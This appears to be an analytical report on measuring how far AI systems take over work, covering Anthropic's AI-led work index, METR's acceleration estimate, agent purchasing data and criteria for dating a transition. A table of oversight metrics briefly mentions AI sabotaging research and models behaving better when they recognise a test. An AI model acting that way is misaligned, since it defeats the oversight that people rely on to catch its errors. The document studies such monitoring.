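4. One Claude model researched how staff and AI carry out each category of work.
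5. Another Claude model rated each category from 0 to 5.

In August, Claude led 26% of the work, up from under 1% in February. Over 90% was at level 3 ("collaborates") or above, and none was fully autonomous.

A category adds nothing to the AI-led share until it reaches level 4, and then it adds its whole weight, so the large rise in the share doesn't mean that Claude's contribution grew 26-fold. If the 378 categories had equal weight, the number of AI-led categories would have risen from at most three to about 98. Many of those could have been near the top of level 3 in February and needed only a modest improvement to reach level 4.

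At level 4 a person still supervises and approves the output, so the 26% can include work at both the approval stage and the exception stage. It therefore doesn't measure how much work goes ahead without human approval. OpenAI's unassisted completion rates come closer to measuring independence, but they cover only the tasks that researchers chose to delegate.

### How far the ratings can be trusted

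Anthropic compared Claude's ratings with those of its staff. Claude and a staff member chose the same level 59% of the time and were within one level of each other 97% of the time. Two staff members chose the same level only 35% of the time.

Staff may have agreed with Claude more than with each other because Claude behaves like an average of many staff. Suppose each task has a typical rating, which each staff member gives 59% of the time and Claude always gives. Claude then agrees with each person 59% of the time, while two people both give the typical rating 0.59², or 35%, of the time. Two people would sometimes agree on another rating too, so this doesn't match the observed rates exactly. If Claude does behave like an average, it would be a better rater than any one staff member. The comparison is only fair, though, if staff gave their ratings before seeing Claude's.

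The 97% figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because someone who rated every task 3 without looking would be within one level of every rating from 2 to 4. The main result depends on the boundary between levels 3 and 4, so a one-level error there matters a great deal.

Suppose the check covered 100 equally weighted tasks, Claude put 26 of them at level 4, and staff disagreed with Claude on 41. If staff put all 26 at level 3 and no others at level 4, the AI-led share by their ratings would be zero. If all 41 disagreements were over tasks that Claude put at level 3 and staff put at level 4, the share would be 67%. Both extremes are unlikely, but the agreement rates don't exclude them. If staff moved ten tasks out of level 4 and ten others into it, the share would still be 26%. The most useful extra figure is therefore the AI-led share according to staff ratings alone.

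Errors of this kind matter less for the trend. A rater who is slightly too generous in both months would still find a big increase between them. But the raters have to judge February and August by the same standard, which is hard if the records of February's work are less detailed.

### What a frozen basket misses

Freezing the basket prevents a company from raising its score just by doing more of the work that AI already leads. But the basket slowly stops resembling the company's work. Epoch AI's example is a memo summarising findings, which AI systems may not need to write if they can share results in other ways. AI might also make progress in ways unlike human research, which a list of human tasks would miss entirely.

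The basket also omits new tasks. If staff start spending a day a week checking agents' experiments, a basket drawn up earlier gives that checking no weight. The fixed weights don't reflect growth in volume either. If agents run ten times as many experiments in December as in July, running experiments still counts for the same share of the basket.

Anthropic may have found no fully autonomous work partly because it started its sample from its staff's records, where a job that agents began and finished without anyone might not appear. Anthropic has tens of thousands of agents running at once, so it could have a fair amount of such work. The result is good evidence that people still take part in the tasks staff deal with, but weaker evidence about everything agents do.

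Using a basket of July tasks can also distort a comparison with February. If staff had stopped doing some tasks by July because AI had made them unnecessary, those tasks would be missing from both months' ratings.

Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) reports that Anthropic will publish its measures regularly. Anthropic will therefore eventually need a new basket, and it should then rate the old and new baskets for the same month. Suppose that in December AI leads 40% of the July basket and 50% of a new one. AI's share of the July basket would have risen from 26% in August to 40%, and the other ten points would come from changing the basket.

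### Letting Claude rate Claude

Having staff research and rate hundreds of categories every few months would be expensive, and staff agree with each other too rarely for one person's rating to be reliable. Using a model is therefore reasonable, but it creates some problems that a human panel would not.

The model that researches a task and the model that rates it may miss the same things, so the second isn't an independent check on the first. The rating model could also easily overestimate what an agent contributed, because an agent's work leaves a detailed log, while a researcher who has the decisive idea on a walk may leave only one line about it in Slack.

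The rater may change too. If Anthropic replaces it with a newer Claude model that gives 4s more readily, the index will rise even if the work stays the same. The company can detect this by having the new model re-rate August's evidence. If the result is 31% instead of 26%, five points of any later increase may be due to the change of rater.

According to PyTorchKR, outside verification would require companies to use a common method, and a third party or another company's model to check the rating model. The check should include the research step, because a model that reads only Claude's summary of the evidence would inherit any mistakes in it. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, because a high figure advertises its product and supports its chief executive's call to slow AI development, while a low one may reassure regulators.

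### METR's assessment of the speed-up

The index measures who does the work, but not whether the company progresses faster as a result. METR studied that question from inside Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equal to about two and a half full-time people worked there from 12 August to 29 October. The team held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute (the computing power used to train models), staff numbers and AI use. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the team did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

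METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate relies on an index that combines scores from many benchmarks.

| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main estimate, Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
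| Range under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

At the bottom of that range, there is hardly any acceleration. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations for why the figure is lower when all developers' models are included. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The benchmarks also have fewer difficult questions left, which makes recent progress harder to measure.

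METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the acceleration, which is a share of the increase in pace, not of all the research being done. If the old pace was 1 and the new one is 2, AI added 0.8, and the pace without that contribution would have been 1.2. If the new pace is really only 1.3, AI added 0.24. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but thinks factors other than AI probably played a part in late 2025.

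A rough calculation suggests that much of AI's benefit comes from work it doesn't lead. Suppose the weights in Anthropic's index correspond to working time, and the 26% of work that AI leads took no time. The whole workload would then go 1 / (1 − 0.26), or about 1.35, times as fast. METR's central figures imply that AI raised the pace from 1.2 to 2, a factor of about 1.7. The calculation ignores the extra experiments that agents make possible, but it fits METR's finding that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers saw "signs of life".

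Readers can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose that redactions had occurred, and it published a table of the kinds of evidence it could not discuss, including estimates of progress in algorithms and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter.

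The assessment is still better evidence than a company's own statement. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. The team published its doubts alongside its estimate. It also disclosed that one member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work. But METR depends on companies for access, and acknowledges that it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions. Even so, it publicly disagreed with Anthropic on the same day about whether some models had crossed an early warning threshold.

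### Fourteen metrics instead of one

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics for tracking how far AI automates its own development and the consequences. The metrics are meant to track the extent of automation, the pace of AI progress, and the *oversight gap*, the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. The table adds one way each metric could mislead if a company used it alone.

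| Metric | How it could mislead |
|---|---|
| 1. AI's scores on tests of research skills | Real projects have vaguer goals than tests. |
| 2. Trials comparing AI, people, and people with AI | The result depends on how skilled the people are. |
| 3. Share of deliberate sabotage that oversight catches | An AI told to sabotage may behave unlike one that does so unprompted. |
| 4. Tests for deception and other misaligned behaviour | Models may recognise the test and behave better. |
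| 5. Yearly fall in the compute needed for a given score | People may have found the improvement without AI. |
| 6. Staff's estimates of how much AI helps them | People judge their own productivity badly. |
| 7. AI's part in high-stakes decisions | Staff may not notice how much its advice sways them. |
| 8. How researchers divide their time | Time spent reviewing may not be careful review. |
| 9. Share of AI's outputs with defects, by level of oversight | Nobody counts the defects that nobody finds. |
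| 10. Incidents where AI undermined real research | Better detection makes the number rise. |
| 11. Number of researchers and spread of their performance | A hiring freeze can have other causes. |
| 12. How the company divides its compute | Some kinds of research need far more than others. |
| 13. Compute's share of research spending | Chip prices may rise. |
| 14. Actions AI may take, and the approval each needs | Staff may not use the permissions. |

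Metric 13 shows why one number isn't enough. A company that spends $800 million on compute and $200 million on researchers has a compute share of 80%. If chip prices rise by half and it buys the same number of chips, the share rises to 86% without any change in who does the research. If researchers also report handing over more decisions (metric 7) and spending less time on experiments (metric 8), automation is a more likely explanation for the increase.

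Some changes could be manageable alone but are more worrying together. Chan and colleagues give the example of AI taking a larger role in high-stakes decisions while its outputs contain more defects. This combination suggests that the company is relying more on a system that is becoming less reliable, or that its oversight isn't keeping up.

For metric 12, Anthropic reported that safety research used 6% of the company's AI research and development compute in one week of July, and 12% of the compute for the AI-led part of that work. Anthropic points out that safety research usually needs less compute than training a leading model, so the 6% doesn't measure its whole effort on safety. Outsiders have not checked the split. METR had planned to, but Anthropic stopped that part of the assessment before METR had reached a conclusion.

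Staff surveys are easy to run, but their results can be unreliable. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, because of problems including its sample size, its framing, and questions that weren't detailed enough. Earlier METR research had also found that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such questions.

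Chan and colleagues suggest that companies start on oversight with metrics 7, 8 and 14, which are the most feasible. The invoice company already has a version of metric 14 in its register, which lists the payments that need approval. It could add metric 8 by recording the hours the clerk spends on reviews. For information that a company considers too sensitive to publish, Chan and colleagues propose confidential reports to auditors or governments, possibly combined into industry totals.

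### The share of code that AI writes

Claude writes over 90% of Anthropic's code, according to the technology news site The Decoder. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* put the figure at 80% in June 2026. The higher figure does not necessarily mean that people do only a tenth of the work.

Suppose an engineer used to spend 40 minutes deciding what a change to a program should do, six hours writing it, and 80 minutes reviewing and testing it. An agent now writes the change in 15 minutes, and the engineer does the rest as before. AI writes all the code, but the engineer's work takes 120 of the 135 minutes. The engineer also chooses what to build and can reject the result. In Anthropic's study of Claude Code sessions, users likewise made most of the planning decisions, while Claude made most of the execution decisions.

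The example also shows why review becomes the constraint. The change takes a little over two hours instead of eight, and a faster agent could save at most another 15 minutes. The Next Web reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. That puts pressure on the company to reduce review, but doing so would not change the share of AI-written code, which would be 100% whether an engineer read every line or the agent deployed its own changes.

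The amount of code is no better a measure of progress. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as they did from 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that if each line is as good and as concise as before, this increase implies coding agents have more than doubled researchers' effective output. Others at METR disagree with the modelling. If AI uses twice as many lines to do the same thing, the eightfold increase in code is only a fourfold increase in work done. Even a fourfold increase is double METR's estimate of how much the pace of improvement has risen.

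The share still indicates who types the code, which matters for training new engineers and tracing the source of bugs. A company that wants to know whether AI also controls its software should count the changes that go live without a person reading them, and record who set the goal for each project.

### The share of chats classed as automation

Anthropic's Economic Index sorts conversations by how the user works with Claude. In *automation*, the user hands over a task with little discussion, or passes back only error messages until the result works. In *augmentation*, the user develops the work with Claude, asks it to explain something, or has it check a draft.

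The classification describes how the conversation went, not who decides what happens next. If the invoice clerk asks Claude to write a reply to a supplier and Claude produces a finished letter, the chat counts as automation. But the clerk chose to write to the supplier and can still edit or discard the letter, so in the terms used for the invoice workflow, this is the recommendation stage. A long discussion in which Claude persuades the clerk to pay a doubtful invoice would count as augmentation, even though Claude had more influence over the outcome.

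The automation share also leaves out work that people never bring to Claude. If staff bring it one task in ten and hand over half of those completely, the share is 50%, but they have handed over only 5% of their tasks.

The measured share of automation depends heavily on whose use is sampled. In Anthropic's September 2025 report, about 49% of conversations in the Claude app counted as automation, compared with 77% of use through the public API. Most API requests are sent by programs, which rarely involve any back-and-forth over a draft. If the API's share of total use grew, the combined automation figure would therefore rise even if neither group changed how it used Claude.

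In the January 2026 report, automation in the app had fallen to 45%. Claude had not become less capable, so the fall reflects changes in what people used it for and how they worked with it. To find out whether users had also kept control of the results, Anthropic would need to follow a sample of chats to the end and record whether the user accepted, changed or discarded what Claude produced.

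## Counting purchases and payments completed by agents

Payment networks record every purchase that passes through them, so their data can help measure delegation across a whole market, for which nobody can draw up a task basket. If the networks can tell which purchases AI agents made, the agents' share of transactions shows how much of their buying shoppers have delegated. Estimates for Black Friday 2026 ranged from about a fifth of sales to about one order in 6,000, mostly because they counted different things.

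### What counts as an agent's purchase

The table sets out four possible numerators, from widest to narrowest, for a shopper who buys a $200 coffee machine.

| What the count includes | The coffee machine | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| AI influenced the purchase | The shopper asks a chatbot which machines last longest and buys one elsewhere a week later. | Recommendation |
| AI sent the shopper | The shopper clicks a link in the chatbot's answer and pays on the shop's website. | Recommendation |
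| An agent completed the checkout after approval | The agent fills the basket, shows the total and pays once the shopper says yes. | Approval |
| An agent bought under a standing instruction | The shopper told the agent last month to buy the machine if its price fell to $200, and it does. | Exception or automated |

An agent acts only in the last two rows, and it acts without the shopper's approval only in the last one. A monthly coffee bean subscription fits none of the rows, because it involves no AI.

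Agents' share of purchases can be measured by number of orders or by money, and within one payment network or across all retail. Landymore's *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (2026), citing the New York Times, reports that the payment company Stripe handled $20 million in agent orders between Black Friday and Cyber Monday (27 to 30 November). Over the same weekend in 2025, Stripe processed more than 578 million transactions worth over $40 billion, according to FF News' *Businesses on Stripe Processed More Than $40 Billion*. Agent orders therefore made up about 0.05% of the money.

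Agents' share of orders is smaller than their share of spending because their purchases averaged $248 from Friday to Sunday, while the average Stripe payment is about $69. At $248 each, $20 million is about 81,000 orders, or one in 7,000 Stripe transactions. Both shares are slightly too high if Stripe's total has grown since 2025. But they may understate agents' share of shopping, since Stripe's transactions include payments such as software subscriptions.

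Dividing the same $20 million by all online spending worldwide that week would give a share of about 0.006%. That is a lower limit, because the $20 million leaves out payments agents made through other networks.

### Where the Black Friday figures came from

The largest figure is a forecast by Salesforce, which sells AI shopping agents to retailers. The Agile Brand Guide's *Salesforce Data* (2026), a repost of the company's announcement, gives it as $75.8 billion in "AI-driven sales". International Business Times' *AI Shopping Agents Took Black Friday by Storm* (2026) reports that Salesforce expected $357 billion in global spending for the week, which would make the AI-driven share 21%. This is the broadest count, and it includes purchases that people completed themselves.

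A year earlier, Salesforce had expected AI agents to "influence" $73 billion of the week's sales, which came to $336.6 billion. That is 22%, so by this measure AI's share barely changed between the two years, even though agents that can pay had become widely available. Salesforce's wording has also varied, and readers could easily take the title of another of its pages, *AI and agents account for $262 billion of 2025 holiday spend*, to mean that agents did the buying.

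AI commonly influences shopping. *What to know before using AI agents for Black Friday shopping* (Bisaha, 2026) cites a National Retail Federation finding that 59% of US shoppers planned to use AI for their holiday shopping that weekend. *The First Agentic Holiday Season* (The Agile Brand Guide, 2026) reports Salesforce's findings that, during the week, one in five shoppers started with AI and brands with their own shopping agents increased sales 69% faster than traditional retailers. "69% faster" could mean growth of 8.5% instead of 5%, and retailers that install such agents may have been growing faster anyway.

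The share of shoppers whom AI *sent* to a shop is much smaller. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) cites an analysis by the consultancy Bain, which found that AI assistants account for less than 1% of retailers' web traffic. But *Black Friday’s Biggest Spenders Let AI Lead the Way* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that visits from AI brought in 126% more revenue each than other visits on Black Friday, according to the software company Adobe. If AI sends 1% of visits and each brings in 2.26 times as much as other visits, AI accounts for about 2% of online revenue. This is only a rough ceiling, because the two findings come from different samples.

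Counts of checkouts completed by agents are even smaller. Manic (2026), in *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday*, reports one order in about 6,150, or 0.016%, which is close to the one in 7,000 that Stripe's figures imply. The article compiles numbers from the weekend, so anyone who quotes its ratio should also name the network it came from.

According to press reports, Adyen, another payment company, put agents' share of transactions at under 0.5%, and International Business Times put the share for autonomous agents at under 1%. Both figures are upper limits, so they are compatible with 0.016% but also with much higher shares. Adyen (2026) processed $49 billion over the weekend, and 0.5% of that is $245 million, about 12 times what agents spent through Stripe.

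| What the figure counts | Share | Who supplied it | What they sell |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI influenced the purchase | 21% of spending (forecast) | Salesforce | Shopping agents for retailers |
| AI sent the shopper | At most about 2% of online revenue | Adobe and Bain | Analytics software; consultancy |
| An agent completed the checkout | About 0.05% of the money on one network | Stripe | The wallet that many agents pay with |
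| An agent bought under a standing instruction | Unknown | | |

### How agent orders grew 197-fold

*Agentic BFCM 2026* (2026), by Forter, which sells fraud prevention to online shops, reports that agent orders on Forter's network from 26 to 30 November were 197 times their level in the 2025 peak season. Forter counts only orders that an agent placed and keeps them separate from sales that AI referred or influenced.

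A multiple like this reveals little about the share unless the starting point is known. If agent orders grow by a factor *m* and all orders by a factor *g*, then

new share = old share × *m* / *g*.

Spending on Forter's network grew by 19%, which can serve as an estimate of *g*. If agents placed one in 6,150 orders there in 2026, they placed about one in a million in 2025. If agent orders rose 197-fold again, they would still make up only about 3% of all orders.

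Other evidence supports a starting count near zero. HUMAN Security, which sells protection against bots, found that in August 2025 about 87% of AI agents' traffic went to product and search pages and rarely reached the checkout. As late as June 2026, an Adyen executive said the industry was barely above zero, in PYMNTS's *Adyen on Agentic Commerce* (2026).

Agent spending through Link, Stripe's digital wallet, rose to 115 times its 1 September level, an annual rate of over $1 billion, according to FinWave Japan's *Stripe、BFCMのAIエージェント購買額は9月1日比115倍 小売・旅行が中心* (2026). An annual rate of $1 billion is $2.7 million a day, which puts spending on 1 September at about $24,000. Using the weekend's average of $5 million a day instead puts it at about $43,000. In either case, agents were making only 100 to 200 purchases a day through Link at the start of September.

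Over nearly the same period, Forter's count of agent orders rose only 16-fold. The two companies' counts cover different agents. Konrad (2026), in *Data*, reports that Meta's assistant Muse, Instinct and xAI's Grok pay through Link, while OpenAI was not yet using Link for agent purchases in October. Forter's count includes ChatGPT, which was already placing orders through a *commerce protocol* in early September. This is a direct connection that lets an agent check out without using the shop's web pages.

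Forter's breakdown accounts for most of the difference. Agents that work through a shop's ordinary pages, as Muse and Grok do, placed 15% of agent orders in the week of 7 September and 80% in the week of 23 November. If the total grew 16-fold, orders from these agents grew about 85-fold, while orders through protocols grew less than fourfold. Muse, which Meta introduced in September, now places over half of the agent orders Forter sees. Stripe's 115 is therefore mostly the result of new products arriving on a network that previously had almost no agent orders.

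Some of this growth may not last, because 41% of the people who bought through an agent over the weekend were doing so for the first time, perhaps out of curiosity. But FinWave Japan reports that 56% of first-time users made a second purchase. It says in the same announcement that 78% of people with nine purchases made a tenth, though people who have used an agent nine times in a few months are already enthusiasts.

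### Purchases that still need the shopper's yes

Stripe counts a purchase if the user told an agent to complete it, so the count doesn't show whether the user also confirmed the final price. Stripe's product descriptions suggest that users generally did. FX News Group's *Stripe presses ahead with building economic infrastructure for AI* reports that when Stripe launched Link for agents, it promised a one-time card for each task and added that "you approve each payment". Stripe says Muse pays with the customer's saved payment method at shops that accept Link, and elsewhere gets a single-use card limited to "the approved purchase".

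If that requirement still applied in November, nearly all of the $20 million was at the approval stage. Under such a requirement, agents could handle half of all retail sales and the no-touch rate would still be zero. Shoppers may, however, give no more thought to approving a purchase on their phones than the invoice clerk gives to a click.

Other products loosen the requirement. OpenAI's Wallet, announced in November, lets agents pay within limits that the customer sets, Wahba reports. A customer who allows an agent to spend up to $100 a week on groceries has moved those purchases to the exception stage. But the headline counts from Stripe and Forter don't separate such purchases from approved ones. A payment company could fix this by publishing the share of agent purchases that customers confirmed individually, the share that went through under a limit, and how often customers refused a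 basket the agent had prepared.

### What keeps the share low

Many shops block automated visitors, and most purchasing agents look like automated visitors. Forter warns that shops that challenge every automated browser also turn away customers who use agents. It recommends judging the identity and intent behind each order, the kind of service it sells. Some retailers object to the agents themselves. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 over a browser agent that shopped on Amazon's site. Agents can avoid the problem by using protocols, but only at shops that support them.

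Low trust among shoppers is a second limit. Wahba reports that 54% of adults have used AI for at least one shopping task, but only 23% trust it to handle transactions. In July, Vaughn's *Stripe Built the Most Comprehensive Agent Payment Stack in Fintech* gave a figure of 14%, though the surveys may have asked different questions. Caution is reasonable, because when Visa sent 22 agents on 15 shopping trips each for a TV, a laptop and a hair appliance, only 57% of the trips produced a suitable purchase or suggestion.

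But distrust can't be the whole explanation. If the 23% who trust AI with transactions were typical shoppers and gave agents 1% of their orders, agents would place 0.23% of all orders, about 14 times Manic's figure. Most people who say they trust an agent with a purchase evidently haven't used one much. Ernie Tedeschi, Stripe's head of economic research, calls it "a three-month-old technology". A marketing director quoted by Landymore doubts that shopping is a problem people want solved.

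Even willing shoppers have a reason to hesitate, because they may be liable if something goes wrong. More banks are telling customers who use AI agents that they are responsible for losses, even if someone hacks the agent, according to a November TechCrunch report that Landymore links to. US debit card rules generally don't treat a payment as unauthorised if the customer gave the person who made it access to the account. The rules refer to a person, so how they apply to software is unsettled.

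Payment rules can also require the payer to confirm a purchase. The EU generally requires payers to authenticate online payments in a way that ties their approval to a specific amount and recipient. It exempts some small payments and regular payments of the same amount to the same recipient. An agent that buys from a different shop each time would often need a new confirmation, no matter how much its owner trusted it.

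### Stripe's levels of agent shopping

Stripe's annual letter for 2025 describes agent shopping as a series of levels, based on what shoppers no longer have to do. EMARKETER's *Stripe appraises agentic commerce landscape in 2025 annual letter* reports that Stripe thought AI could so far manage only the first two. Stripe sets no numerical threshold for any level. The last column of the table suggests an indicator for each.

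| Level | What changes for the shopper | Possible indicator |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No web forms | The agent fills in the address and payment details. | Share of orders in which an agent completes the checkout |
| 2. Descriptive search | The shopper describes a need instead of typing keywords. | Share of purchases that begin in an AI chat |
| 3. Memory | The agent remembers sizes, tastes and budgets. | Share of agent orders for which the shopper did not restate them |
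| 4. Delegation | The agent chooses and buys within a budget. | Share of agent orders without individual confirmation |
| 5. Anticipation | The agent buys before the shopper asks. | Share of orders with no request, and how many of those shoppers return |

Completing the checkout comes first here, although it is one of the narrower numerators. An agent that types in the address for a coffee machine the shopper has already chosen is at level 1, and Forter and Stripe may count that order the same way as one where the agent chose the machine. The 197-fold rise is therefore good evidence of progress at level 1, but it doesn't show that shoppers have reached level 4. Data on returns would help separate the levels, because shoppers are probably more likely to dislike a product when the agent had more say in choosing it.

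### How trading became automated

Software already handles a large share of transactions in financial markets. Currency trading has some of the cleanest data because the trading platform EBS recorded whether each order came from a keyboard or through a computer interface. *Rise of the Machines* (Chaboud, Chiquoine and colleagues, 2014) used these records to track the growth of computer trading from 2003. By the end of 2007, a computer was on at least one side of about 60% of euro-dollar trading, up from almost nothing, and about 80% of euro-yen trading.

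Counting every trade with a computer on at least one side makes the computers' share look larger. Suppose computers place half of all buy orders and half of all sell orders, and the two are matched at random. A computer is then involved in 75% of trades, but computers are on both sides of only 25%. A similar ambiguity would arise in retail if a shopper's agent bought from a shop's agent.

Share trading took longer, and its data are worse. *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld, 2011) describes a rise in algorithmic trading from near zero in the mid-1990s to as much as 73% of US trading volume in 2009. The 73% was an outside estimate for high-frequency trading, which is only one kind of automated trading. The New York Stock Exchange's data did not identify which orders came from algorithms, so the three economists inferred automation from the number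 of electronic messages relative to the value traded.

In 2014 the European Securities and Markets Authority measured high-frequency trading in 100 European shares in two ways. One counted firms whose main business was high-frequency trading. The other counted trading by any firm that changed or cancelled its orders fast enough.

| Denominator | By firms' main business | By speed of changing orders |
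|---|---|---|
| Value traded | 24% | 43% |
| Number of trades | 30% | 49% |
| Number of orders | 58% | 76% |

Estimates of fast traders' share of activity range from 24% to 76% for the same stocks in the same month, depending on the method. Classifying firms by their main business misses fast trading by investment banks. Counting orders gives the highest figures because fast traders cancel most of their orders. Similarly, a count of the baskets that shopping agents fill would exceed a count of their purchases, because not every basket leads to a purchase.

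The four or five years that currency trading took are a poor guide to how long shopping will take. EBS opened an interface to computers, whereas many shops try to keep them out. Trading firms also risk their own money and employ specialists to test their software. They could benefit from speed only if they stopped approving each order, so they went almost directly to standing instructions. A shopper loses little by taking ten seconds to confirm the purchase of a coffee machine, so agents could come to handle most purchases while shoppers still confirm each one.

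Regulators eventually improved the trading data by asking for more detail. Since 2018, EU firms have had to state in their transaction reports which person or algorithm made the investment decision and which was responsible for executing it. Payment networks could add two similar fields to the record of each agent purchase, one for who chose the product and one for who approved the payment.

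## Deciding that a transition has occurred

Even with complete records, someone must decide how much delegation counts as a transition. Claiming that the invoice workflow "has gone over to the agent" requires a rule for interpreting the figures, and different rules can give different dates. The change that matters most here is in real authority, when the agent's judgement replaces a person's in settling the routine cases. A criterion is too early if it is met while people still settle those cases, and too late if it remains unmet long after they have stopped.

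### Six criteria

Each of the following criteria is reasonable, and each can fail in both directions.

| Criterion | Met too early | Met too late |
|---|---|---|
| An indicator passes a fixed level, such as a no-touch rate of 90% | Few complex invoices arrive in August, so the rate reaches 91% before falling back to 80%. | One invoice in eight is a genuine dispute. The agent has settled the rest for two years, but the rate never passes 88%. |
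| It stays there for a set time, such as three months | The company runs a three-month trial and then ends it as planned. | The agent takes over every routine invoice on 1 January, but nobody can declare the change until April. |
| Silence now means that the action goes ahead | Only 100 invoices arrive a day, and the clerk reads them all before the six o'clock payment run. | The clerk still has to click "approve", but has done so without reading for a year. |
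| Removing the person would leave outcomes unchanged | The agent makes no errors for a month, so even an attentive clerk refuses nothing. | A clerk who no longer reads the invoices refuses 2% of them at random. |
| The company could no longer return to manual work | The only staff who can enter payments by hand resign, but a manager still studies each payment the agent prepares. | Staff practise manual processing every month, although the agent has run the routine cases for three years. |
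| Responsibility has formally moved | The board makes the head of automation answerable for payments in January, but the agent starts in June. | The clerk's name stays on every payment because nobody has rewritten the job description. |

The fourth criterion comes closest to measuring real authority, but it needs a tolerance for how much outcomes can change. If the agent is wrong on 1% of invoices and the clerk catches 40% of its errors, removing the clerk changes only 0.4% of outcomes, but at 10,000 invoices a month that is 40 more bad payments. Seeded errors help with the lucky month in the table, but they can't measure how much the clerk's checks deter fraud. A dishonest supplier may start padding invoices after learning that nobody reads them.

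The silence and responsibility criteria can be dated exactly, since the company changes a setting or signs a document on a particular day. But both concern the company's rules, and people can stop judging cases without any change of rule. Formal responsibility also can't pass to the agent, at least under current law, so the sixth criterion shows which person or firm is answerable. The fifth measures dependence, which matters for planning because a company that can't go back needs a stronger agent and better safeguards. But a company can also depend on software that decides nothing.

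### Four dates for one workflow

Suppose the invoice company begins the year at the approval stage. In May it changes its default so that routine payments go out at six o'clock unless the clerk objects. Each month it plants 50 errors. The figures are invented.

| Month | If the clerk does nothing | No-touch rate | Seeded errors stopped, of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Payment waits | 0% | 41 |
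| February | Payment waits | 0% | 38 |
| March | Payment waits | 0% | 12 |
| April | Payment waits | 0% | 9 |
| May | Payment goes out | 78% | 10 |
| June | Payment goes out | 91% | 8 |
| July | Payment goes out | 88% | 9 |
| August | Payment goes out | 92% | 11 |
| September | Payment goes out | 93% | 9 |
| October | Payment goes out | 94% | 10 |

A manager who requires three consecutive months with a no-touch rate of at least 90% dates the transition to August but can't announce it until the end of October. An auditor who asks when the clerk began to miss most of the agent's errors dates it to March. The clerk stopped 24% of the seeded errors that month, with a 95% interval of about 14% to 37%, so chance is unlikely to explain the low rate. The silence criterion gives May, and requiring only one month with a no-touch rate above 90% gives June.

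The choice of date changes what the company learns from its own experience. Suppose the agent makes 100 real errors a month and the clerk catches them at the same rate as the seeded ones. The average number of bad payments rises from 64 a month to 80 if August is the dividing line, but from 21 to about 80 if March is. The August comparison makes removing the clerk look almost harmless because it counts five months of careless approval as the human standard.

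May is still the right date for a customer or an insurer who wants to know when payments started going out without human approval. August is more useful for staffing because by then the clerk's workload had fallen for good.

### OpenAI's research intern

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he believed the company would have an automated AI research intern by September 2026, according to The Information's *Nvidia’s New Hedge Against Chip Competitors?*. He said it would run on hundreds of thousands of chips, but did not specify a test it would have to pass.

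OpenAI declared the goal met on 6 September 2026, "according to our measurements". By the announcement's definition, the intern "can carry out" clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take an experienced researcher a few days.

OpenAI did not specify what success rate counts as "can carry out". In October, agents completed 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks unassisted, which would meet a threshold of 30% but not one of 50%. The definition allows human direction, so a test that counts assisted successes would be fairer, but it would also need a threshold. It would need longer tasks too, because a few days is several times four to eight hours, the longest duration for which the September announcement states a result in its text.

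Much of OpenAI's data measures how much its researchers used AI. By mid-August, the median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices outside customers pay, and the heaviest tenth used more than $7,000. Experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, although OpenAI notes that its computing power had also grown. Researchers asked fewer questions in a main technical support channel, and one team stopped holding help sessions. These measurements are good evidence that agents had become part of daily work, but they don't compare an agent with an intern.

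OpenAI researcher Noam Brown had already made that comparison informally in July, when he told The Information that he would choose the company's latest model over a human research intern for most tasks. If the criterion were a senior researcher's preference, OpenAI could have declared success two months earlier. A stronger test would give the same 50 tasks to agents and interns, then have researchers grade the results without knowing who produced them.

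The declaration is about capability, so it doesn't show that researchers have given up any decisions. According to OpenAI, people still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to deploy a system. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what its agents wrote. A laboratory could therefore have an automated intern while a person still approves every experiment.

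OpenAI also judged its own success, and Fortune (2026) points out that the announcement carried the company's name instead of an individual author's. OpenAI's next goal is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The company could publish the tasks, the pass mark and the name of an outside judge well before then.

### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

Anthropic's criterion is much more precise, yet people who had seen the evidence still disagreed about whether the company had met it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, gives two ways to reach the threshold. One is for its models to be able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which has three parts:

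- Anthropic must "observe or expect" capabilities to improve at double the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and double the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
- It must be plausible that automated research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or computing power.
- A continuation of the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

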